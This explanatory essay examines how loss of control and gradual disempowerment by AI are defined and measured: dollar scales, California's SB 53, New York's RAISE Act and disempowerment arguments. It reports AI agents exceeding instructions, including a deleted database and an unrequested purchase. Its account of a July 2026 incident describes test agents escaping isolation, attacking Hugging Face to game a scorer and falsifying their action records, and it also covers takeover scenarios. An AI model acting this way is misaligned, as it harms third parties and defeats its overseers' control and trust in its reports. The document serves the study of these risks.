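The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. It describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report used a stricter definition, under which loss of control occurs only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

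Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compare the two definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, which also priced one AI scenario by analogy with the Great Depression. Read literally, the EU wording covers events that have already happened. In one, a coding assistant deleted a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest one. Neither user could reliably direct the system, but the stricter definition excludes both events because there was no lasting struggle to regain control. Stix and colleagues doubt that the EU meant to include such cases, because the Code reserves "systemic risk" for significant effects on the European market.

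They also point out that the 2025 report is unclear about whether control counts as lost when people could regain it, but only with great difficulty and expense. The new edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), settles this by describing scenarios in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older wording.

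One leading definition therefore now includes cost, specifically the cost of regaining control, which can be very different from the damage done. Suppose copies of an agent have spread through a payments network's computers without yet doing any damage, and removing them would mean closing the network for a month. The cost of regaining control would be enormous, but GDP would fall only if the operators decided to close the network. This measure is close to Sunstein's test for irreversibility, which is based on the cost of undoing a change.

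Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, define loss of control as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. They assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to this, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not a probability. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. The studies cover systems available up to mid-2025, so they are weak evidence about newer ones.

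The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Uuk and colleagues both focus on "active" loss of control, in which an AI system works around human oversight. They set aside "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer oversee them. That slow loss of influence belongs with disempowerment.

### Apollo Research's dollar scale

Because there are so many definitions, Stix and colleagues looked at what writers describe when they imagine losing control. They reviewed 130 works and kept passages that explained in detail how AI would lead to an outcome that fit at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. This left 40 scenarios, of which 12 had an outcome specific enough to price.

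They wanted to place each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both stopping the AI system from doing more damage and halting any process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a line of falling dominoes partway, without having to stand the fallen ones back up.

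Stix and colleagues use economic impact to measure both severity and persistence. For severity, they argue that disasters usually cost more when they hurt more people, and they cite research on power cuts, pandemics, wars and hurricanes. For persistence, they argue that a process which is harder to interrupt will last longer, and that longer blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises cost more. Economic estimates are also standardised and readily available.

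The costs range from billions to hundreds of trillions of dollars, so they use a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. Multiplying the cost by ten adds about 7 points. The table lists all 12 scenarios and their scores under this formula.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Basis of the estimate | Score |
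|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | Average of world wealth and an older estimate that values a life at $50,000 | 100 |
| AI releases a lethal virus | $120 trillion | 25% to 35% of humanity dies, at $50,000 each | 96 |
| Society has to shut down an automated economy | $16.7 trillion | The Great Depression | 90 |
| AI helps terrorists to release bioweapons | $14.4 trillion | Covid-19 | 89 |
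| Security AI locks people out of vital systems | $13.3 trillion | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole United States | 89 |
| AI-directed forces clash in Asia | $5.5 trillion | Lost trade in a conflict over Taiwan | 86 |
| AI imposes blackouts on the grid | $2.26 trillion | Three months of unmet demand in the US and EU | 84 |
| An email assistant makes people distrustful | $6.32 billion a year | US medical costs of extra anxiety disorders | 66 |
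| AI copies itself and steals money | $3 billion | The sum stolen | 64 |

From the resulting graph they derive three grades:

- Deviation: the event causes some harm or inconvenience, costs less than $1.4 billion and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control: the event causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can contain it.
- Strict loss of control: the event is as severe as possible and permanent, as human extinction would be.

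Stix and colleagues based the $1.4 billion line on a 2011 US government assessment of national threats, which set a threshold of $1 billion for cyberattacks on data, and adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment used a threshold of $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, which would have made the line ten times lower. Stix and colleagues found no published dollar figure for existential catastrophe and describe their upper line as illustrative.

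### What the scale leaves out

Stix and colleagues use one cost estimate per scenario for both severity and persistence, so every point on their graph lies on a single diagonal line. They explain that the scenarios rarely describe persistence in any detail, and that they consider the two measures roughly equivalent for these 12. But a shared estimate can't represent an event that is high on one axis and low on the other. Uuk and colleagues describe bounded loss of control this way when they summarise the grades, as high in severity and low in persistence. A shared estimate also can't represent an AI system that nobody can shut down but that has done little harm so far. If the harm is exactly zero, the event has no score, because zero has no logarithm.

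Cost can be a poor measure of persistence, as the two cheapest scenarios show. In the theft scenario, an AI system hacks into other computers and runs copies of itself there. It bribes people to approve its work, and it harasses anyone who tries to stop it and empties their bank account. In the email scenario, a popular writing assistant gradually makes people anxious about communicating. Users could stop using the assistant whenever they noticed the problem, yet it scores higher for persistence because the medical bills in its scenario come to more than the money stolen in the other.

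Cost also gives odd results at the top of the scale. A median banking crisis on a world scale, at $35 trillion, would score 92 for both severity and persistence. Haldane's highest estimate for the 2008 crisis, $200 trillion, would score 97, above the virus that kills at least a quarter of humanity, at $120 trillion. The virus ranks lower because its estimate counts only deaths, at $50,000 each, whereas Haldane counted all future lost output. The order would be the same without logarithms.

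That price is 1/200 of the about $10 million per life that US agencies use. Applied consistently, it would value the harm from an event that killed 27,000 people and did no other damage at $1.35 billion, just inside the grade for "some harm or inconvenience". At $10 million per life, the same event would cost $270 billion, but any disaster that killed 55 million people would reach the threshold for existential catastrophe, although more than 99% of humanity would survive. No single price per life therefore gives sensible thresholds for both grades.

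The filter for concreteness creates a different problem, because it favors scenarios that can be priced. It removed 28 of the 40 scenarios, some because their cost was too uncertain to estimate meaningfully. Stix and colleagues observe that the remaining 12 all cost more than $1.4 billion, and infer that writers don't use "loss of control" for smaller events. That is a reasonable reading of the 12, but a story that ends with people unable to correct the systems they depend on, and with no particular disaster, would be hard to price and would probably be removed. They acknowledge that extinction may be overrepresented because it is unusually easy to price.

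Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their scope because it is so uncertain, but two of the four extinction scenarios in their appendix involve it. One is from the philosopher Leonard Dung, who considers extinction the most likely form of permanent human disempowerment. The other is from Joe Carlsmith, who treats extinction as one salient route to disempowerment. Stix and colleagues value both scenarios at $543.5 trillion, the figure for everyone dying. This may be fair to what Dung and Carlsmith expect, but it means the scale has a value for disempowerment only when it kills everyone.

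Stix and colleagues concede that economic impact may not be a perfect proxy and suggest alternatives, such as scoring the damage to each affected person's health between 0 and 1, or measuring well-being. They also warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which people are on course for disaster but no damage has appeared yet. Better measures of damage would not help in that case. The three grades are still useful as descriptions, since a deleted database and an extinct species plainly call for different responses, but dollars are a weak basis for deciding which grade an event belongs in.

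### Thresholds in law and company policy

California made a similar choice in law when it enacted SB 53, which covers the most capable AI models, in September 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. CounselStack's copy of the codified law gives the same figures.

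Either deaths or dollar losses can qualify under California's definition, so the state did not have to put a price on a life. But evading control counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could lead to one or the other.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovery. There are four kinds. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and loss of control of a model, and both count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This kind requires no harm, but deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

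New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The amended text from the New York State Senate has the same thresholds as California's law, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

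*The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill whose text is dated 22 July, instead lists "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident without requiring any injury or cost. The table compares how the bill, SB 53 and Apollo Research's scale apply to some invented events.

| Event | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under the federal bill? | Apollo Research's grade, by cost |
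|---|---|---|---|
| An escaped agent destroys property worth $2 billion | Yes | Yes | Bounded |
| An escaped agent injures one person | Yes | Yes | Deviation |
| Copies of a model run on outside servers and nobody can shut them down, but they have done no harm | Only if the model deceived its developer and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes | Deviation at most |
| A thousand separate failures cost $10 million each, with no injuries | Only those that involve such deception | Only those in which people lost control | Deviation, a thousand times |

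The last row matters most for large populations of agents. The failures cost $10 billion in total, ten times California's threshold, but no single incident comes near the threshold. A prosecutor could argue that failures with a common cause are one incident. That argument might be difficult to make for an emergent failure, because the harm need not trace back to a fault in any one agent.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, sets its thresholds much higher. Version 2, from April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the framework rates a model High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further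 development until its safeguards meet the standard for that level.

These ratings depend on what a model could do, so OpenAI can act before anyone gets hurt. The framework covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It does not cover loss of control, although xAI and the South Korean company Naver list it in their frameworks. A model that evaded its developers would affect OpenAI's rating only if it also had a dangerous capability in one of the three covered areas.

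### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

These thresholds can be applied to a real attack from July 2026. While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of its agents, some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

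OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and were looking for other ways to get a passing score. METR concludes that the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

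METR's evidence has limits. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential details, though METR states that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed except where the report notes it. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. The exact counts may be wrong, but there is little doubt that large-scale cooperation occurred.

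There seems to be no published estimate of what the attack cost. METR gives a dollar figure only for its own work, which used about $400,000 of free credits for running AI models. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything about the incident, so an estimate may still appear, but nothing public suggests that the cost would approach $1 billion.

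On that assumption, the attack would be a deviation on Apollo Research's scale. It was probably a loss of control under the EU's definition, since OpenAI could not reliably direct agents that it had tried to isolate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and there is no sign that it was either. Activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but METR doesn't know why those runs ended, so the timing is poor evidence of how quickly OpenAI could have stopped the attack.

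How SB 53 applies is less clear. As far as anyone has reported, the attack doesn't meet its conditions on casualties or cost. But agents also extensively researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale. This might satisfy the condition on deceiving a developer, because the test was designed to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer and not the company's safety monitoring, or that the episode didn't show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Either way, the only condition that might apply has no casualty or dollar threshold. New York's act was not yet in force.

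A cost estimate would also have missed the agents' cooperation, which is the most informative part of the attack. METR found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others information. It would have been wrong to assume that isolated agents would fail independently, like loans to unrelated borrowers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't swarm and escape from test environments.

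The cost of the attack depended heavily on the agents' goal, which happened to be finding clues about a scorer. If the same 700 agents had cooperated just as well to get into hospital records or a payment system, the damage could have been far greater, even though OpenAI would have had the same amount of control. The attack still did little damage, so this doesn't justify treating it as a catastrophe. Whether incidents that do little damage tend to come before ones that do more is a separate question.

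METR records such events by what the agents did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. It wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. A count like this includes failures that cost nothing, but it gives a faked test result the same weight as an attack on a company.

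### Why dollar thresholds are still useful

The case for dollar thresholds is mostly practical. An insurer or a court can add up the damage to a data centre without access to the model that caused it, and without settling whether the model "evaded control". SB 53 applies similar reasoning to which companies it covers, directing California's Department of Technology to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

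Measuring harm in dollars also lets governments compare different dangers. Stix and colleagues borrowed from a US assessment that set economic thresholds for both floods and cyberattacks. Such thresholds help a government with a limited budget decide what to prepare for. Uuk and colleagues likewise want regulators to avoid diverting resources from risks with stronger evidence. Regulators would soon stop reading incident reports if they received one whenever a chatbot ignored an instruction.

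Enforcement may be the best reason for a dollar threshold. A company facing a penalty will contest any vague term in the law. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control partly as behaving "in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity", and a court would struggle to apply that to a particular case. A threshold of $1 billion leaves less to argue about, although the parties may still dispute what caused the loss. The penalties are small by comparison. California caps them at $1 million per violation, and New York has cut its maximum for a first violation from $10 million to the same amount, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

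These are good reasons to act when the damage is large, but they don't show that control is intact when the damage is small. Uuk and colleagues warn that in the most severe scenarios, people may be unable to detect the incident, trace its cause or recover from it. A cost threshold depends on all three to some extent, since someone has to notice the loss, attribute it to a model and still be able to enforce the law. It therefore works best for failures that most institutions survive.

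A law can use both kinds of test, as SB 53 does in a limited way with its condition on deception. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* goes further and grades incidents largely by the state of the control mechanisms. At the highest level, those mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures don't work, although that level also includes large-scale harm in its description.

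Regulators could measure part of this directly by asking a company to shut down a random sample of its agents without warning, then recording how long it took and how many kept running. These measurements, in minutes and percentages, would be available before any loss occurred. They would be less reliable for models that behave differently when they detect a test, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests.

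## Disempowerment in a growing economy

A company may be able to shut down all its AI agents and still have no real choice about using them, because it would lose its customers to rivals that kept theirs running. If most companies, ministries and media outlets were in that position, people would have lost much of their influence over society without losing control of any single system. This disempowerment can happen while people remain well off. Output is an especially poor measure of it, because the automation that reduces people's influence may also make the economy grow faster.

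### Why institutions serve people

Many accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow alternative in which no AI system has to seek power. Its argument has six steps.

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, although nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and these institutions also need human labour and thought in order to function.
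3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Institutions affect one another, so when one drifts away from what people want, others may follow.
6. If enough of them drift, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable to secure what they need to survive.

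Much of the argument depends on the second step, particularly the claim that institutions serve people because they need people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of buying a coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas cooperate to supply it because the customer has money, and most customers have money because their work is useful to someone else. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and payments for labour are about 60%. If AI does the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what workers want.

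States depend on people too. They need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who obey orders. The chance that police will refuse to fire on a crowd limits what any government can do, but automated security forces would remove that limit. Culture has a weaker safeguard. An ideology that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them, but it could outlast them if AI systems could spread it without human believers.

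Ordinary incentives could disempower people without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human approval for each decision will be slower than one that doesn't. A government that keeps people in charge of defence may fear falling behind a rival. Students have less reason to train for work they expect AI to take over, which leaves fewer skilled people and speeds up the change. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of those profits on lobbying, as tobacco companies did for decades.

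In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) argues that harms such as disinformation, lower wages and concentrated wealth could together do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. He claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI might help. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that gradual disempowerment poses a substantial risk, but they too offer mechanisms and historical parallels rather than measurements.

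### Richer people with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy around them is rich.

Suppose output is 100 today and people direct all of it, meaning they decide what it is used for. Output grows by 10% a year for 20 years, reaching 673, while the share that people direct falls at a steady rate, to 20% in one case and 5% in another.

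| Year | Output | People direct, if their share falls to 20% | People direct, if their share falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 161 | 108 | 76 |
| 10 | 259 | 116 | 58 |
| 15 | 418 | 125 | 44 |
| 20 | 673 | 135 | 34 |

In the first case, people end up with 35% more than they started with but only a fifth of the total. In the second, they direct two thirds less than they used to. Output loss is zero in both cases, because output never falls below its earlier trend.

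Whether people can still afford necessities also depends on prices. Suppose food, housing and fuel cost 25 at the start. If their prices rise in line with other prices, people can afford them in both cases. But AI companies would compete with people for land and energy. If that doubled the price of necessities relative to other goods, they would cost 50, more than the 34 that people direct in the second case. If it made them six times as expensive, they would cost 150, more than people direct in either case. Kulveit and colleagues point out that entertainment might become very cheap at the same time, so people could have plenty of it but not enough food. Even if people together directed enough to buy necessities for everyone, some might go without, because a few rich owners could direct most of the 135.

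One could reasonably ask what is wrong with the first case, since people have more than before and few of them would want to manage the other four fifths of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues reply that humanity would still have lost the ability to direct economic resources towards its own ends. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the states where they live.

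People who direct a fifth of the economy can spend that share as they like, but they may not be able to stop a war or change how others use a river. They also depend on whoever directs the rest to respect their share. Relative disempowerment therefore removes some options immediately and makes absolute disempowerment harder to prevent.

### Companies that trade mainly with one another

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells a story in which this happens through ordinary business. Companies adopt software that recommends management decisions, and it works so well that managers let it run their staff, so competitors have to do the same. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, increasingly deal with one another because they negotiate and deliver faster than companies run by people.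 Once they also have robots that can build almost anything and software that improves itself, they no longer need anything from outside. Critch calls this network a production web.

GDP would count much of this as growth. It leaves out the steel used to make a machine, because the machine's price already includes it, but it counts the machine as investment even if the machine's only use is to make more machines. Two economies can therefore have the same GDP even if one produces mostly food, housing and healthcare and the other produces mostly factories that build factories.

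The web also sells people many goods at very low prices. The low prices make it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because competition law in Critch's story depends on whether consumers are worse off. In one version, the automated companies move to countries with looser rules, where GDP booms, while stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. By the time people agree that they want to stop the web, they depend on it for basic needs, and shutting it down would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people die out.

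Markets never crash in this scenario, and the companies could keep producing even after everyone had died. The earlier estimate that extinction would cost about 400% of a year's GDP over four years assumed that production needs people, which would not be true in a production web.

No single agent causes the outcome, so it is an emergent failure. Critch tells the story three times with the same ending, changing whether managers or engineers automate first and how banks respond. He compares the process to friends walking to a restaurant. Any of them can lead, and if one wanders off, the rest keep going. In the production web, competition keeps the companies going, so correcting or shutting down one would not change the direction of the others.

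The story is weakest where companies stop serving their owners. An AI manager that worked for its shareholders could invest heavily for years and still pay them when they asked. Critch's companies could gradually stop serving their owners if each board let its AI manager report less often to avoid slowing the company down, and the boards could not agree to slow down together. This is possible, but only if oversight slows companies greatly and governments cannot impose the agreement that the boards want. A company or country might also give up little by continuing to support people. In the worked example, necessities cost 25, which is less than 4% of an output of 673. The story shows how disempowerment could happen without a crisis, but it is not evidence of how likely that is.

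### The point of no return and world GDP

People could lose influence without GDP falling, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that a sudden acceleration in growth could come too late to warn them. He was responding to other forecasters, some of whom defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast.

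Kokotajlo cares about a different date, the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe, even if its effects come later. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two might require different capabilities and take different lengths of time to follow once those capabilities exist. For example, AI able to transform the economy might exist in year 4 but take eight years to spread, so that growth accelerates in year 12. If AI able to dominate a government exists in year 5 and takes two years to do so, the point of no return comes in year 7, five years before growth accelerates.

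There are reasons to expect delays of this kind. Speeding up the whole economy requires designing products, building factories and making AI cheaper than the workers it replaces. Influencing a political faction might take only one system, even if it costs a million dollars a day to run and is far too expensive for ordinary office work. Instead of taking power, an AI system might only have to persuade officials that its safeguards work, when many respected people already believe that they do. Rival governments could also keep their best AI secret, which would slow growth while the danger increased.

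Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. World GDP was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity, and its growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. He thinks that by 1850, people outside Europe had long passed the point at which they could easily have prevented European dominance. He also quotes a prediction by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that AI's effects will resemble the Industrial Revolution but arrive 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the changes that took 150 years between 1700 and 1850 would take 18 months to 15 years.

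Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy, since other cases might fit better and it is unclear what in colonial history corresponds to an AI system with the wrong goals. It has other weaknesses:

- World GDP hid losses that regional figures would have shown. War, forced labour and disease killed most of the Indigenous population of the Americas, so output there must have fallen steeply.
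- The date of 1700 is debatable. China and Mughal India were still independent and had enormous economies. Britain took control of Bengal only after 1757, and China lost the First Opium War in 1842, when industrialisation was well under way.
- European dominance looks settled by 1700 partly because we know what happened next.

The analogy still shows that a large part of humanity can lose its independence while world output looks normal. It gives no reason to think this is the usual order of events, and Kokotajlo doesn't claim that it is. He says the point of no return could also coincide with faster growth or come years after it.

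He considers the objection that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a catastrophe, so growth should accelerate somewhat before a catastrophe occurs. He replies that growth might speed up only once AI had automated a large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that those tasks might already include the ones needed for a takeover. He agrees that the market value of leading AI projects would be a better signal than GDP.

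AI has become visible in GDP since he wrote. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites a White House report finding that AI investment added 1.3% to US GDP in the first half of 2025. This figure measures spending on AI rather than what AI systems do, so it helps little in judging how much influence people still have.

### Ownership, votes and early warnings

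Even if their wages fell to nothing, people could keep their influence if they owned the AI companies and were entitled to the profits. Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid technological change. England's landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

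This is a good precedent for relative disempowerment, but a poor one for absolute disempowerment, because many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations. They also lost power to other people rather than to machines. A bigger problem with relying on ownership is that most people own very little capital. If a few thousand shareholders kept control of the AI companies, nearly everyone else could be disempowered even though humanity as a whole would not be. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest a scale for human agency from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence), but they acknowledge that it doesn't specify how that influence is distributed.

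Voters could address this by taxing AI profits and sharing them out. Kulveit and colleagues respond that this would move the problem to the state. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work needs them to be productive and cooperative, whereas citizens who live on government payments need the government. A formula that Irwin and colleagues take from the economists Korinek and Lockwood shows how quickly the old relationship could weaken:

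maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε describes how responsive the taxable labour base is. If ε is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, a government could raise up to 46% of GDP by taxing labour when workers receive 60% of income. The maximum falls to 18% when they receive 20%, and to 5% when they receive 5%.

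Oil states are the usual precedent for governments that don't depend on taxing work. Many citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live comfortably but have little say in government, which is closer to relative disempowerment. Irwin and colleagues are wrong to claim that most citizens of these two countries live in abject poverty, a claim they also make about Venezuela. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Democracy can evidently survive this kind of income if strong institutions exist before it arrives.

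Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the use of AI models. At a rate of 10%, for example, a company would pay 10 cents on each dollar of AI use that it billed to final customers. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such taxes while governments still have an incentive to look after their citizens. The tax would replace lost revenue and could pay for redistribution. But it wouldn't restore the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose, because the government would still depend on AI rather than on its citizens' work.

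Another objection is that voters would see wages and labour's share of income falling, and would demand action long before that share reached 5%. But wages might not fall early enough to warn them. In a simulation that Kulveit and colleagues present, inspired by work by Korinek and Suh, wages rise while AI automates some tasks and then collapse before it has automated all of them. In that case, workers' pay would be rising for most of the period in which they could still act.

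A clear warning doesn't guarantee a quick response either. Irwin and colleagues describe Engels' Pause, a period of about 40 years from 1790 when British output per worker rose rapidly while real wages stagnated. Workers later gained higher pay and the vote, which is encouraging, but factories still needed them at the time.

Early signs in the job market are mixed. Irwin and colleagues cite 2025 research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, which found that in occupations exposed to AI, job prospects had worsened for people starting out but not for experienced workers.

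Disempowerment might stop if warnings led to strikes, new laws or a halt in AI development. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that companies and countries that hold back will lose ground to those that don't. This explains why acting alone is difficult, but it doesn't show that governments would fail to act together.

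### Slow adoption under human control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and that people can and should stay in control of it. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it did much for productivity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. In a survey they cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey is two years old, so it is better evidence of the gap between trying a technology and depending on it than of how much people use AI today.

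They also expect work to change rather than disappear. As AI takes over more tasks, more jobs will consist of specifying what it should do and checking the results. People can control AI systems without approving every action, by auditing them before use, monitoring them for unusual behaviour, limiting their access and installing circuit breakers that stop them automatically. Companies will mostly do this by choice, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable, and regulators can deal with the exceptions. Among self-driving car companies, for example, cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit.

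Slow adoption would help, because governments would have more time to strengthen courts, taxes and voting systems. But it doesn't refute the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who assume gradual change from the start. The worked example also spanned two decades. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly argues that gradual effects don't imply that AI is a normal technology.

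The disagreement is mainly about whether competition would preserve or erode human control. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if people must approve every AI decision, the reviewers will either approve decisions without scrutiny or lose out to a less safe system. They think that lighter forms of oversight avoid this problem, but companies could face pressure to cut back on those too. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, although competition between states is one of the main pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

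The self-driving example supports Narayanan and Kapoor only for visible failures. A car that hits a pedestrian leads to an investigation. A company that makes good decisions without human involvement has satisfied customers and rising profits, so neither the market nor a safety regulator has an obvious reason to intervene. On current evidence, their forecast is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is close, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will happen eventually.

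### Measuring influence

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect small losses of control until they had already given up their authority. It calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Without one, researchers have to rely on partial indicators. The table includes several that Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

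| Indicator | Possible sign of disempowerment | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | People earn less of the income | People may still own the companies |
| Household consumption as a share of GDP | The economy produces less for people | High investment may be for people's future benefit |
| Share of major company decisions that AI makes | People choose less | People may set the goals and be able to overrule the AI |
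| Spending by AI systems without supervision | AI directs more resources | The spending may still serve people well |
| Complexity of laws | Citizens can't understand the rules | Laws can become complex without AI |
| Share of AI decisions that people can reverse | People can't correct mistakes | People may not notice the mistakes |

Labour's share is the easiest of these to find. Kulveit and colleagues describe it as remarkably stable in the United States, at about 60% for over a century, although some other measures of it have declined since about 2000. If the share was already falling before modern AI, it would be harder to tell how much of any further fall AI had caused. Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and other capital.

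Researchers can measure influence over individuals more directly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. The tool rated each conversation's potential to push someone in one of these directions.

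The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked Claude to write romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations on which users had submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The proportion with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to rise, especially after May 2025. They don't know why, and the mix of users giving feedback may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. If that reflects what customers want, it counts against the idea that market forces will keep people in control, since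 a company could lose business by making its assistant less willing to decide for users.

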